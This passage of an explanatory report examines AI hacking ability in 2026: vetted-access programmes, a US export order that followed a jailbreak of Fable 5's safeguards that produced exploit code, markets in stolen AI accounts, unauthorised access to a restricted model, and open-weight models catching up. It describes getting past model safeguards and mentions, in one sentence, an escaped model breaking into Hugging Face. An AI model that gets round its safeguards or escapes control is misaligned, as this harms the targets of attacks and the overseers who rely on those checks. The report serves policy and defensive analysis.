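| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
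| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models, but normally not on the Astra models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and use of GPT-5.6-Cyber |

GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved AISI's Zero Energy range in every attempt, is on general sale with standard safeguards. OpenAI loosens them only for organisations with Daybreak Red. Its newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a separate approval.

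Anthropic and OpenAI both ask individuals for proof of identity and a paid plan, and neither lets individuals apply for its higher levels. Anthropic publishes more detail than OpenAI about what it wants from organisations. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and evidence of recent work, such as a client reference. It must also confirm that it carries out background checks. OpenAI asks organisations about their security skills and intended work, and considers how much each applicant could improve security more widely.

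The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page lists several reasons an honest firm might fail verification, including the risk that a government could force the firm to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

Applicants also have to wait for a decision. Anthropic aims to decide within two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access, because it reviews each application with the US government. A tester who needs help during an attack can't wait two weeks, so the programmes are much more useful to organisations that apply before anything goes wrong.

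### Government testing before release

Government institutes test some models before release. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this under voluntary agreements with major developers, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. Britain's AISI has tested GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5's safeguards before release. These tests give developers a chance to fix problems, but CAISI can't stop a release under a voluntary agreement.

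On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking government agencies to create a voluntary process through which developers could submit models with advanced hacking abilities up to 30 days before release, Roll Call (2026) reported. Developers could also work with the agencies to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* that Trump had withdrawn an earlier version over concerns that it might make American AI companies less competitive.

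Trump's AI order expressly rules out using its provisions to create mandatory licensing or approval, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The tests that determine which models it covers are classified. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House also had no plans to publish its framework for reviewing models. Participating companies will know the rules, but outsiders can't judge whether the rules are strict or the government applies them fairly.

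### The June 2026 export order

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the government used a much more forceful power to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The Record's *Anthropic says US government forced it to disable cybersecurity AI models* reported that this appeared to be the first use of such powers to restrict the export of AI models instead of chips or other hardware.

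The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, was using the latest Mythos model and also lost access, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

The government didn't publish the directive, so most of what outsiders know about its terms comes from Anthropic. The company says that the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight that it asked to write the exploit could do so, including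 the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

If those tests are right, switching off Fable 5 took away very little that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government may have had information or worries that it didn't share. But the government's letter gave Anthropic no specific details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order is hard to defend without a public explanation.

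The government partly lifted the order on 26 June, which let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again. It removed the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change and said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

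To get Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Honest users had lost the model for almost three weeks, and the new filter blocks more of their harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to warn it faster about misuse.

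### Should approval be compulsory?

Anthropic objected to how the government had used its power, but not to the government having it. The company wants a law that would let officials block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical evidence. Two days before the order arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for such a power.

A law that lets the government block a model would have to define how serious a weakness must be to justify blocking it. Anthropic believes every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so if one were enough, almost no model could go on sale. But if officials have to wait for a universal jailbreak, they may act only after attackers have found it.

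Anthropic has proposed a scoring system for jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do to use it, and how easily people can find out about it. Anthropic says the weakness behind the June order would score low on the first criterion, since cheaper models could do the same things. The system could make decisions more consistent, but the companies writing it also sell the models whose jailbreaks it would score.

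Governments can also influence access without a formal order. In April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had urged Anthropic not to give Mythos to more organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. In December, Anthropic said it would stop all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. This followed reports that the NSA had pressed AI companies to limit such research, as Martin (2026) wrote in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

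### Have the controls stopped attackers?

The best evidence that the controls work is that Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos in its September account of misuse. If the controls did nothing, one might expect attackers to have chosen the strongest models.

But they had little time to do so, because Fable 5 was on public sale for only about 65 days of the nine months that Anthropic's account covers. Few organisations could use Mythos at all. Anthropic also selected the most notable cases and could report only misuse that it had detected. The controls didn't keep out every rule-breaker. One case outside hacking involved illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on a stronger model's answers.

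Attackers also needed the strongest models less than those models' abilities might suggest. The hacktivist and the Russian-aligned group both succeeded with older and less guarded models. Someone who can already break into a target with Opus may not bother to get past Fable's filters. The lack of cases involving Fable is therefore weaker evidence that its filters work than many failed attempts would be.

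There is better evidence that controls make hacking harder when attackers do run into them. The leading models refused to carry out the Taiwanese operator's attacks. He still stole data with unguarded models, but he probably would have done more damage with the leading ones.

### Does restriction buy time or hold defenders back?

Anthropic's main argument for restricting Mythos was that it would give defenders a head start. By early June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, some of which criminals or spies might otherwise have found first. But users aren't protected from a flaw until the software's maker fixes it and they install the fix. Anthropic says checking, reporting and fixing flaws has become the bottleneck.

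Defenders can't use all of a head start to find flaws, because fixes take time to write and install. Suppose defenders get a model eight months before attackers have an equivalent. If a typical fix takes two months to write and test, and users take three more to install it, only flaws found in the first three months will mostly be closed in time. Getting companies to install fixes faster could therefore help defenders as much as delaying attackers would.

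When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected another company to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities, according to Axios. But OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks later, and AISI soon found that it was nearly as capable. The public version had strict safeguards, so attackers couldn't simply buy access to all the abilities AISI had measured. They had a closer equivalent by early December, when Martin reported that a freely downloadable Chinese model had matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests without refusing any tasks. Eight months is therefore a reasonable upper estimate of how long Glasswing kept defenders ahead of attackers using models without safeguards.

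Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, argued during the June dispute that restrictions mainly affect organisations that "desperately need to test their systems". His company has an interest in the outcome, but he has a point. A criminal whose request is refused can lie, steal an account or switch to an unguarded model, while a tester who won't lie or steal has fewer options. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described widespread frustration in the cybersecurity and technology industries while Fable and Mythos were unavailable.

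Defenders don't always need the most powerful model. CyberScoop reported that organisations had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a security tool based on Claude Opus 4.8, which was already on general sale. It also cited a report in which three security organisations warned that attackers using AI to find flaws were likely to overwhelm defenders in the near term. A company that already has more flaws than it can fix may benefit far more from a model that writes and tests repairs than from one that finds more flaws.

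The argument for restricting access is strongest when a model has an ability attackers can't get elsewhere, such as finding zero-days in widely used software, and when the makers of that software can use the delay to fix the flaws. It is much weaker for routine work such as checking whether a company has patched a known flaw. Attackers can already get help with that from older models, so a refusal hinders defenders more than attackers.

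## How do attackers get access to AI services that ban them?

Attackers often use someone else's account. If a developer bans it, they can steal another or buy one from a thief. Enough people buy stolen accounts to support a market with suppliers, middlemen and discounts.

### Suppliers, resellers and buyers

The trade starts with stolen logins and API keys. An API key is a secret code that lets software use a paid AI service at the key owner's expense. Anthropic says that several criminal groups now seek only access to AI. They often sell it to brokers, who supply resellers.

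A reseller runs a gateway between its customers and the AI companies. The gateway sends each request through one of the stolen accounts, and the reseller switches to another when that account stops working. Google calls these gateways "LLM Mixers" (LLM stands for large language model). According to Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, Google has begun to see some criminals do the break-ins while others sell the access. Anthropic says resellers also open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards.

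By early 2026, some sellers of stolen AI access operated much like ordinary retailers. Techzine reported that the security company Pillar Security had found an operation, which it named Bizarre Bazaar, in which three linked groups found access to AI systems, checked that it worked and sold it. Their shop offered more than 30 AI providers at 40 to 60% below the official price and accepted PayPal, according to Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, calls it the first operation of this kind with a clear marketplace. Researchers' decoy systems recorded 35,000 attacks in December and January, which indicates how hard thieves were looking for access but not how much they stole.

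Many buyers of this access aren't hackers. The people behind a network of fake dating apps got Claude through resellers in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic also accuses several Chinese AI companies of using such services to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved its traffic to a second pool when Anthropic banned them. This is one company's accusation against a competitor, and it doesn't concern break-ins. If it is right, though, banning thousands of accounts at once disrupted Alibaba only briefly because it had others available.

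In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the average price of stolen AI accounts had more than doubled during the year. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) links this to a sharp rise in demand. Prices would also rise if developers had made working accounts harder to get, so their controls could explain part of the increase.

### Loot, computing and cover

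Anthropic identifies three things a thief gains from a stolen key, including something to sell and free computing. The key's owner pays for whatever the thief's agents do, which matters more for agents than for chatbots because an agent may work for hours on dozens of targets.

The third is cover, because the AI company's records attribute the activity to the key's owner, and an investigator who traces it will first find another victim. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties used stolen keys for the whole month-long campaign, and suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

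An intruder is hardest to notice in a busy account. If a software company's programmers make 10,000 requests a day and an intruder adds 200, the total rises by 2%, which is less than it might vary from one weekday to another. In a new account, those 200 requests would be the only activity for the AI developer to examine.

### The reseller that robbed its customers

One group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-50021, whose members spoke Russian and Ukrainian, sold what it advertised as cheap access to Claude. Customers got answers from a different AI model, and the group's software stole the logins for their real Anthropic accounts. The group then sold those logins to other resellers.

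The discount service was therefore getting its access from its own customers. A buyer might not notice the switch, since many people would expect slightly worse answers from a discount service. Changing a password may not help for long. Anthropic describes a similar scheme in which malicious software stayed on the customer's computer and passed on each new login after the customer reset the old one.

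Anthropic doesn't say how many people GTG-50021 deceived. It has a commercial reason to warn people away from cheap resellers, but the warning is sound, because buyers of a suspiciously cheap subscription can't check which model they're using, who is reading their requests or what else the software does.

### An attempt to reach an unreleased model

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial-technology companies. The attacker took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and tried to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it, by extortion or sale.

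The attacker then broke into a system that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations. The system held the vendor's working keys for several AI providers, which gave the attacker access to those providers' models. The attacker switched to these keys and continued attacking the vendor and unrelated targets at the vendor's expense.

In a later campaign, the attacker targeted about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, using one approach that had worked before and adapting it slightly to each. Anthropic doesn't say how many the attacker got into.

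The attacker wanted to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released and tried more than a dozen ways, but all of them failed. Anthropic says that the stolen keys all came from customers and that nobody broke into its own systems. The attacker apparently thought that companies connected to a developer would be easier to break into than the developer itself, and an incident in April suggests that this was reasonable.

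### Has anyone reached a restricted model?

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a handful of people in a private online forum almost certainly began using Claude Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this two weeks later, based on an anonymous source and documents. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the source also provided screenshots and a live demonstration.

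One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group used this person's access and guessed where Anthropic had put the model, with the help of information from an earlier leak at another company. They had been using the model for two weeks, and still had access, when Bloomberg published its report.

Anthropic confirmed it was investigating possible access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* reported. The company said it had found no evidence that the incident affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome.

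Bloomberg's source said the group did not use Mythos for hacking. Anthropic later found no malicious hacking on Mythos, which is consistent with that account, but this finding covers only what Anthropic detected, and the source had an obvious reason to play down the group's behaviour. The incident shows that a small group without approval could use one of the world's most closely held hacking models from its first day. CAL-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a security bulletin from the state of California, credited Project Glasswing with "strong access controls", although it also reported the unauthorised access.

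### Running AI on a victim's cloud account

Attackers can use AI models by breaking into a company's cloud account and switching the models on there. Most large companies rent computing from a cloud provider, which usually also sells access to AI models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes a series of these cases, which Google's Mandiant investigators handled in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. In several of them, the victim had never activated the AI services, so even a company that doesn't use AI can be billed for heavy use.

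The bills grow very quickly. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, gives these figures from the report:

- Fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases.
- In one case, the intruders made more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours, or over 17 a second.
- One resale service ran up almost $1 million at a single victim's expense, while charging its own customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models.

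The service would have had to sell about 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in as much as it cost that victim. It could charge so little because it paid nothing for the computing. The criminals' profits may therefore be far smaller than the victims' losses.

Unit 42 also reported a case, possibly the same one, with nearly $1 million in charges. These cases are probably among the worst, because a company that notices a strange $400 charge and cancels the key is unlikely to hire outside investigators. Unit 42 says criminals can feed a stolen key into a resale service within minutes (Smith, *AI Token Jacking*).

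Some intruders take computing power as well as access to AI models. In April, one rented powerful graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, at a victim's expense, SiliconANGLE reported. Google suspects that UNC6508, the China-linked group, hosts its own model inside victims' cloud systems, which would also give it free computing, Gizmodo explains. Morris reports in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* that China's embassy rejected the hacking allegations. When attackers host their own model this way, the developer has no AI account to ban, and only the victim or its cloud provider can stop them.

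### Why the customer's security matters

Bans and identity checks both depend on knowing who is using an account. If an attacker takes over the account of a hospital that passed every check, the attacker can use the service even though the hospital was correctly approved.

Refusals and automatic filters depend on the request, so someone who steals an ordinary account still faces the same safeguards as other ordinary customers. The most dangerous accounts to lose are therefore those of vetted defenders, whose models refuse fewer requests. Vetting a security firm makes it safer to loosen safeguards for that firm, but the looser safeguards also make its logins more attractive to steal.

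Widening access makes this harder to control. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1% chance of losing control of its access in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is:

*1 − 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of organisations*

If each organisation has a 1% chance of having an account stolen, the chance that at least one does is 39% with 50 organisations, about the size of Project Glasswing at its launch. With 200, about its size after the June expansion, the chance is 87%. The real risk per organisation may be higher or lower than 1%, and a developer may spot a stolen account before anyone does much with it. But the overall risk grows with each organisation added, along with its contractors, and the developer doesn't manage their security.

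Developers' own defences can fail too. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with help from an Anthropic model. Breaking into a company doesn't by itself give attackers its unreleased models, but it brings them closer.

### What providers and customers do about it

AI companies look for accounts that behave like part of a resale network. Anthropic tries to trace these accounts to the organisation behind them and act against the whole group, because banning accounts one at a time achieves little. When its systems detect signs of resale, or of use from a country it doesn't serve, they can require proof of identity, and Anthropic bans accounts that don't provide it. This should work well against a reseller who opened the account under a false name, but it is less useful when an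 intruder is using a real company's key, because the company can prove its identity while the intruder keeps using the key.

Anthropic therefore also needs to monitor established customers' accounts, including those of companies that don't let it keep their data. Without monitoring, those companies' accounts would be good places for an attacker to hide. In September, Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combine automatic monitoring for misuse with no data retention (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*).

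Google advises customers to limit what each key can do, cap spending, and treat any AI service they didn't switch on themselves as a serious security incident. It also recommends login checks that resist phishing. These checks stop a thief who has only a password, but may not stop one who has stolen a logged-in session. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* examined data taken from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and posted online in August. The data contained thousands of working sessions for technology and AI services. Many were for general Google, Microsoft or Amazon accounts, so the number of usable AI accounts was probably much smaller. Okta also has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells login security.

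Spending caps work much better against resellers than against hackers. A reseller with hundreds of customers needs so much computing that it will soon hit any sensible limit, while a hacker may need very little. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt at AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168, so a company that normally spends $2,000 a day and caps spending at $3,000 leaves an attacker who has its key enough room for five such attempts every day. The cap would protect the company from a ruinous bill, but it wouldn't protect the attacker's targets.

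## How soon can anyone download a model that hacks as well?

Attackers who download an open-weight model can run it on computers they control, without stealing an account. The developer never sees their requests, so it can't notice a break-in or ban the person behind it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, explains that anyone with a model's files can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

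The developer of an open-weight model also can't take it back after release. It can stop offering the download, but the copies people already have will keep working. By contrast, Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 for every customer at once in June 2026.

The strongest hacking models have so far been closed, which gives defenders some time before anyone can download something similar.

### How far behind are open models?

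AISI gave open and closed models the same 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. It matched each open model to the closed model with the closest results, then counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. On The Last Ones, the older simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier in November 2025.

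AISI's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months covers both separate hacking tasks and long attacks. Open models were closer to the closed ones on the separate tasks. AISI considers the result for long attacks weaker because it has fewer ranges, the simulated networks used to test them, than tasks. A model that stalls on a range may also have lost track of a long job rather than lacked the hacking skill for the next step. AISI had previously measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

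Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from several hacking tests into an index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, the best open model in October, scored 160. That put it between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), or six to seven months behind. Some of the scores come from only a few tests. Epoch also seems to count back from October, while AISI counts from the open model's release, so Epoch's method gives a longer lag for a model that has been out for a while.

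| Test | Open model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's separate tasks, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI's older ranges, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI's index, October | GLM-5.3 | between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI's newer ranges, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | about 4.5 months |

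### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5

The last row has attracted the most attention, because Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted users. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on 23 October 2026 and published the files in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach this level.

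AISI used three ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones, described in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026). Doing Life imitates a small company's network with antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside with no login details and must get in through a website that AISI deliberately left vulnerable. The third range is Zero Energy, which OpenAI's two Astra models have solved.

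| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so these results can't show which model is better. Average progress is more informative. On Doing Life, Kimi reached step 20 on average and Mythos 5 step 19.

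As in AISI's earlier tests, no security team was watching the networks. AISI didn't compare the two models at writing exploits, and Moonshot itself says Kimi remains behind the best closed models at this. So Kimi has matched Mythos 5 at moving through simulated networks, but not necessarily at everything that made Anthropic restrict the Mythos models.

Kimi refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify or trick it. AISI tested Mythos 5 with the model's safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer can't arrange. An attacker would therefore probably find Kimi more useful than Mythos 5.

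Martin reported that each successful attack cost about $42, but an attacker also has to pay for the failures. If those cost the same, ten attempts at Doing Life would cost $420 for three successes, or $140 each. The single success on the harder version would cost $420. The real figures may be higher, because a model that gets stuck can keep using tokens until it reaches its limit, which was 200 million in these tests.

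### How much warning did defenders have?

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Moonshot promised Kimi's files by 4 November, and if it met that date, 148 days passed between the two releases, or a little under five months. (The lag of four and a half months in the table ends on 23 October, when Kimi first became available.)

Few defenders could use all of that time. Only a small number of organisations had Mythos 5 at first, and they lost access for two weeks in June because of the American government's export order. If, as assumed earlier, a typical fix takes two months to write and three more to reach most users, defenders would have had to find a flaw almost on the day they received Mythos 5 for most users to be protected from it by November.

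Their head start was longer, at 211 days or nearly seven months, if the count starts on 7 April, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners. Epoch AI considers Mythos 5 only a modest improvement on that model in hacking tests.

Nobody knew either figure in advance. Moonshot gave 12 days' notice of the date it planned to publish the files, and AISI published its results on 8 December, about five weeks after that date. A company that waited for an official finding before improving its security would have had no warning.

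### Why the next lag could be different

AISI says its July estimate can't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since repeated at least part of those jumps on schedule. But a few pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, and how long open models lag depends on decisions by a handful of companies.

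One of those companies can catch up quickly. In July, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, tested the earlier Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in 41 attempts, Kimi K3 never produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best models did so 20 times on average.

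Three months later, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. The score on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws rose from 33.3% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). A lab can evidently improve an existing model's hacking a great deal without building a new one. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier set because the tests are different.

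Zero Energy could be a harder barrier. Kimi failed all 12 attempts. Its true success rate could still be as high as about 22%, but it never came up with a complete attack. Open developers might take longer than usual to get past that point, run short of computing power, or stop publishing their best models.

Martin reported that the NCSC expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027. If a lag of four to seven months also applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, an open model of similar ability would appear between March and June.

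### What it takes to run one

A free model can still be expensive to use. The new model is based on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Even if each parameter takes up only half a byte, the files fill about 1.4 terabytes. A good gaming computer might have a graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory, and holding the model would take at least 44 of those cards. A company would normally use a server full of data-centre chips instead.

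That rules out most teenagers working from home, but not a state or a successful criminal gang. Someone without the hardware can rent it or pay a company that already runs the model, as AISI did when it tested Kimi through an API. Paying for access also avoids most of the technical work of setting up a very large model. But the hosting company can keep records and ban customers, so the attacker gives up some of the secrecy that makes open weights attractive.

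The hardware needed to run a model of a given ability also falls over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the best available models within a year (*Open-weight models*). But that finding concerned general ability, and the ability to carry out long hacking operations may take longer to reach home computers.

Attackers already use open-weight models. The hackers whose server Hunt.io found in June used a DeepSeek model to plan their attacks, and the man in Zhuhai connected one to his agent framework. The Taiwanese operator with twelve agents ran models on his own equipment but didn't have enough computing power. Nearly all the known cases predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the attackers used weaker models.

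Epoch AI tested a somewhat newer model, GLM-5.3. Its researchers gave the model security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the number of Firefox users at over 200 million. Installing updates promptly usually protects users against published flaws, but these users had no update to install. The researchers worked in a controlled setting, and an attacker would still have needed to get people to open a malicious page.

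### Did Chinese labs copy American models?

All the open models in these comparisons come from Chinese companies. American officials say those companies stay close behind partly through distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of this when the White House made a similar charge in April 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

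The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses six companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, of collecting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It describes this copying as the core of the companies' development strategy.

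Two days later, Anthropic published accusations against seven labs. It said accounts linked to Alibaba had exchanged nearly 3 million messages a day with Claude at their peak. Otto reported that Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their customers' requests to Claude and presenting its answers as their own models' work.

China rejects all of this. Its embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that the government also dismissed the September accusations. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the American government wants to keep its lead over China. But Anthropic also has the account records, and the agencies agree with its main accusation.

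How much the copying contributed to hacking ability is less clear. The Decoder suggests it may have contributed little, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a copier would collect few useful answers. This would explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and badly at exploits. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the newer model's progress to much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. If that account is right, the United States could stop the copying completely without adding much to the lag in hacking.

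### The case for open models

Many defenders have good reasons to want a model they can run themselves. A hospital can use one to search its own software for flaws without sending the results to another company. A security firm can adapt the model to its work, and nobody can change or withdraw it halfway through a project, as happened to Fable 5's customers in June. Researchers also need the model's files for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's own.

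Open models can also be much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $0.28 per task for DeepSeek's V4-Pro and $12.50, about 45 times as much, for Claude Opus 4.5. A charity that couldn't afford to check all its systems with Opus 4.5 might be able to with V4-Pro.

Open models are also available to honest testers who fail a company's checks. Hugging Face, which an escaped model broke into in July, has used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

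Open release gives attackers the same advantages as defenders. It therefore does the most good where defenders can fix the flaws a model finds before attackers exploit them, and the most harm where they can't. A software company can scan its code before selling it, so an attacker with the same model should find fewer flaws. A small town's water company with ten-year-old equipment may be unable to fix the flaws the model finds.

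No open model matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges until the autumn. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open model for hacking when it came out in June, was still well behind the strongest closed American models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was therefore premature when it argued that month that the debate about restricting models was over. Uren was right that the restrictions would not keep such abilities away from attackers for long, but a few months can be enough to fix some of the most dangerous flaws.

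### Could anyone limit what gets released?

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the company's exploit tasks, while the released version solved 81%. Removing the material reduces the model's ability, whereas people who download a model can often undo its trained refusals. But the reduction was small, and the released version still matched Mythos 5. Moonshot could also have trained the model to refuse to help with cyberattacks, which would have hindered attackers who use it through a hosted service.

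Moonshot says it didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. By its own count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash had already scored 85.7% on the same test. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes a more demanding check that OpenAI carried out before releasing its gpt-oss models. Researchers trained the models to be as capable as possible in dangerous areas such as biology, as a malicious user might, and compared them with models people could already download. Another open model was about as capable, which helped persuade OpenAI to release them.

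Comparing a new model only with existing ones lets small increases in capability add up. If each release is allowed to be 3% more capable than the best one before it, ten releases can raise the level by about a third, though no single developer added much. A fixed limit would avoid this, but somebody would have to choose it and persuade every leading developer to respect it.

AISI thinks that measures in training, safeguards, auditing and access could meaningfully reduce the risk, especially when combined, but that none guarantees safety. Governments have done little to require them. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models doesn't cover open ones.

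Chinese rules could matter more, since Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

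If China keeps that wording, officials could get to examine a powerful model before its developer publishes it, though a simplified process may involve little scrutiny. The exemption for public technology is sensible, because a licence can't recall files that people around the world have already downloaded. But the exemption also means the controls would come too late for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published within weeks of the draft.

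## How does this change the threat from states and from criminals?

AI helps attackers most with whatever was holding them back. A spy agency that is short of experts can get more work done, and a beginner who can't write an exploit can now get one. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat* predicted in 2024 that the effect would be uneven. AI helps less with the problems that follow a break-in, such as spending stolen money or facing retaliation.

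### Strong states

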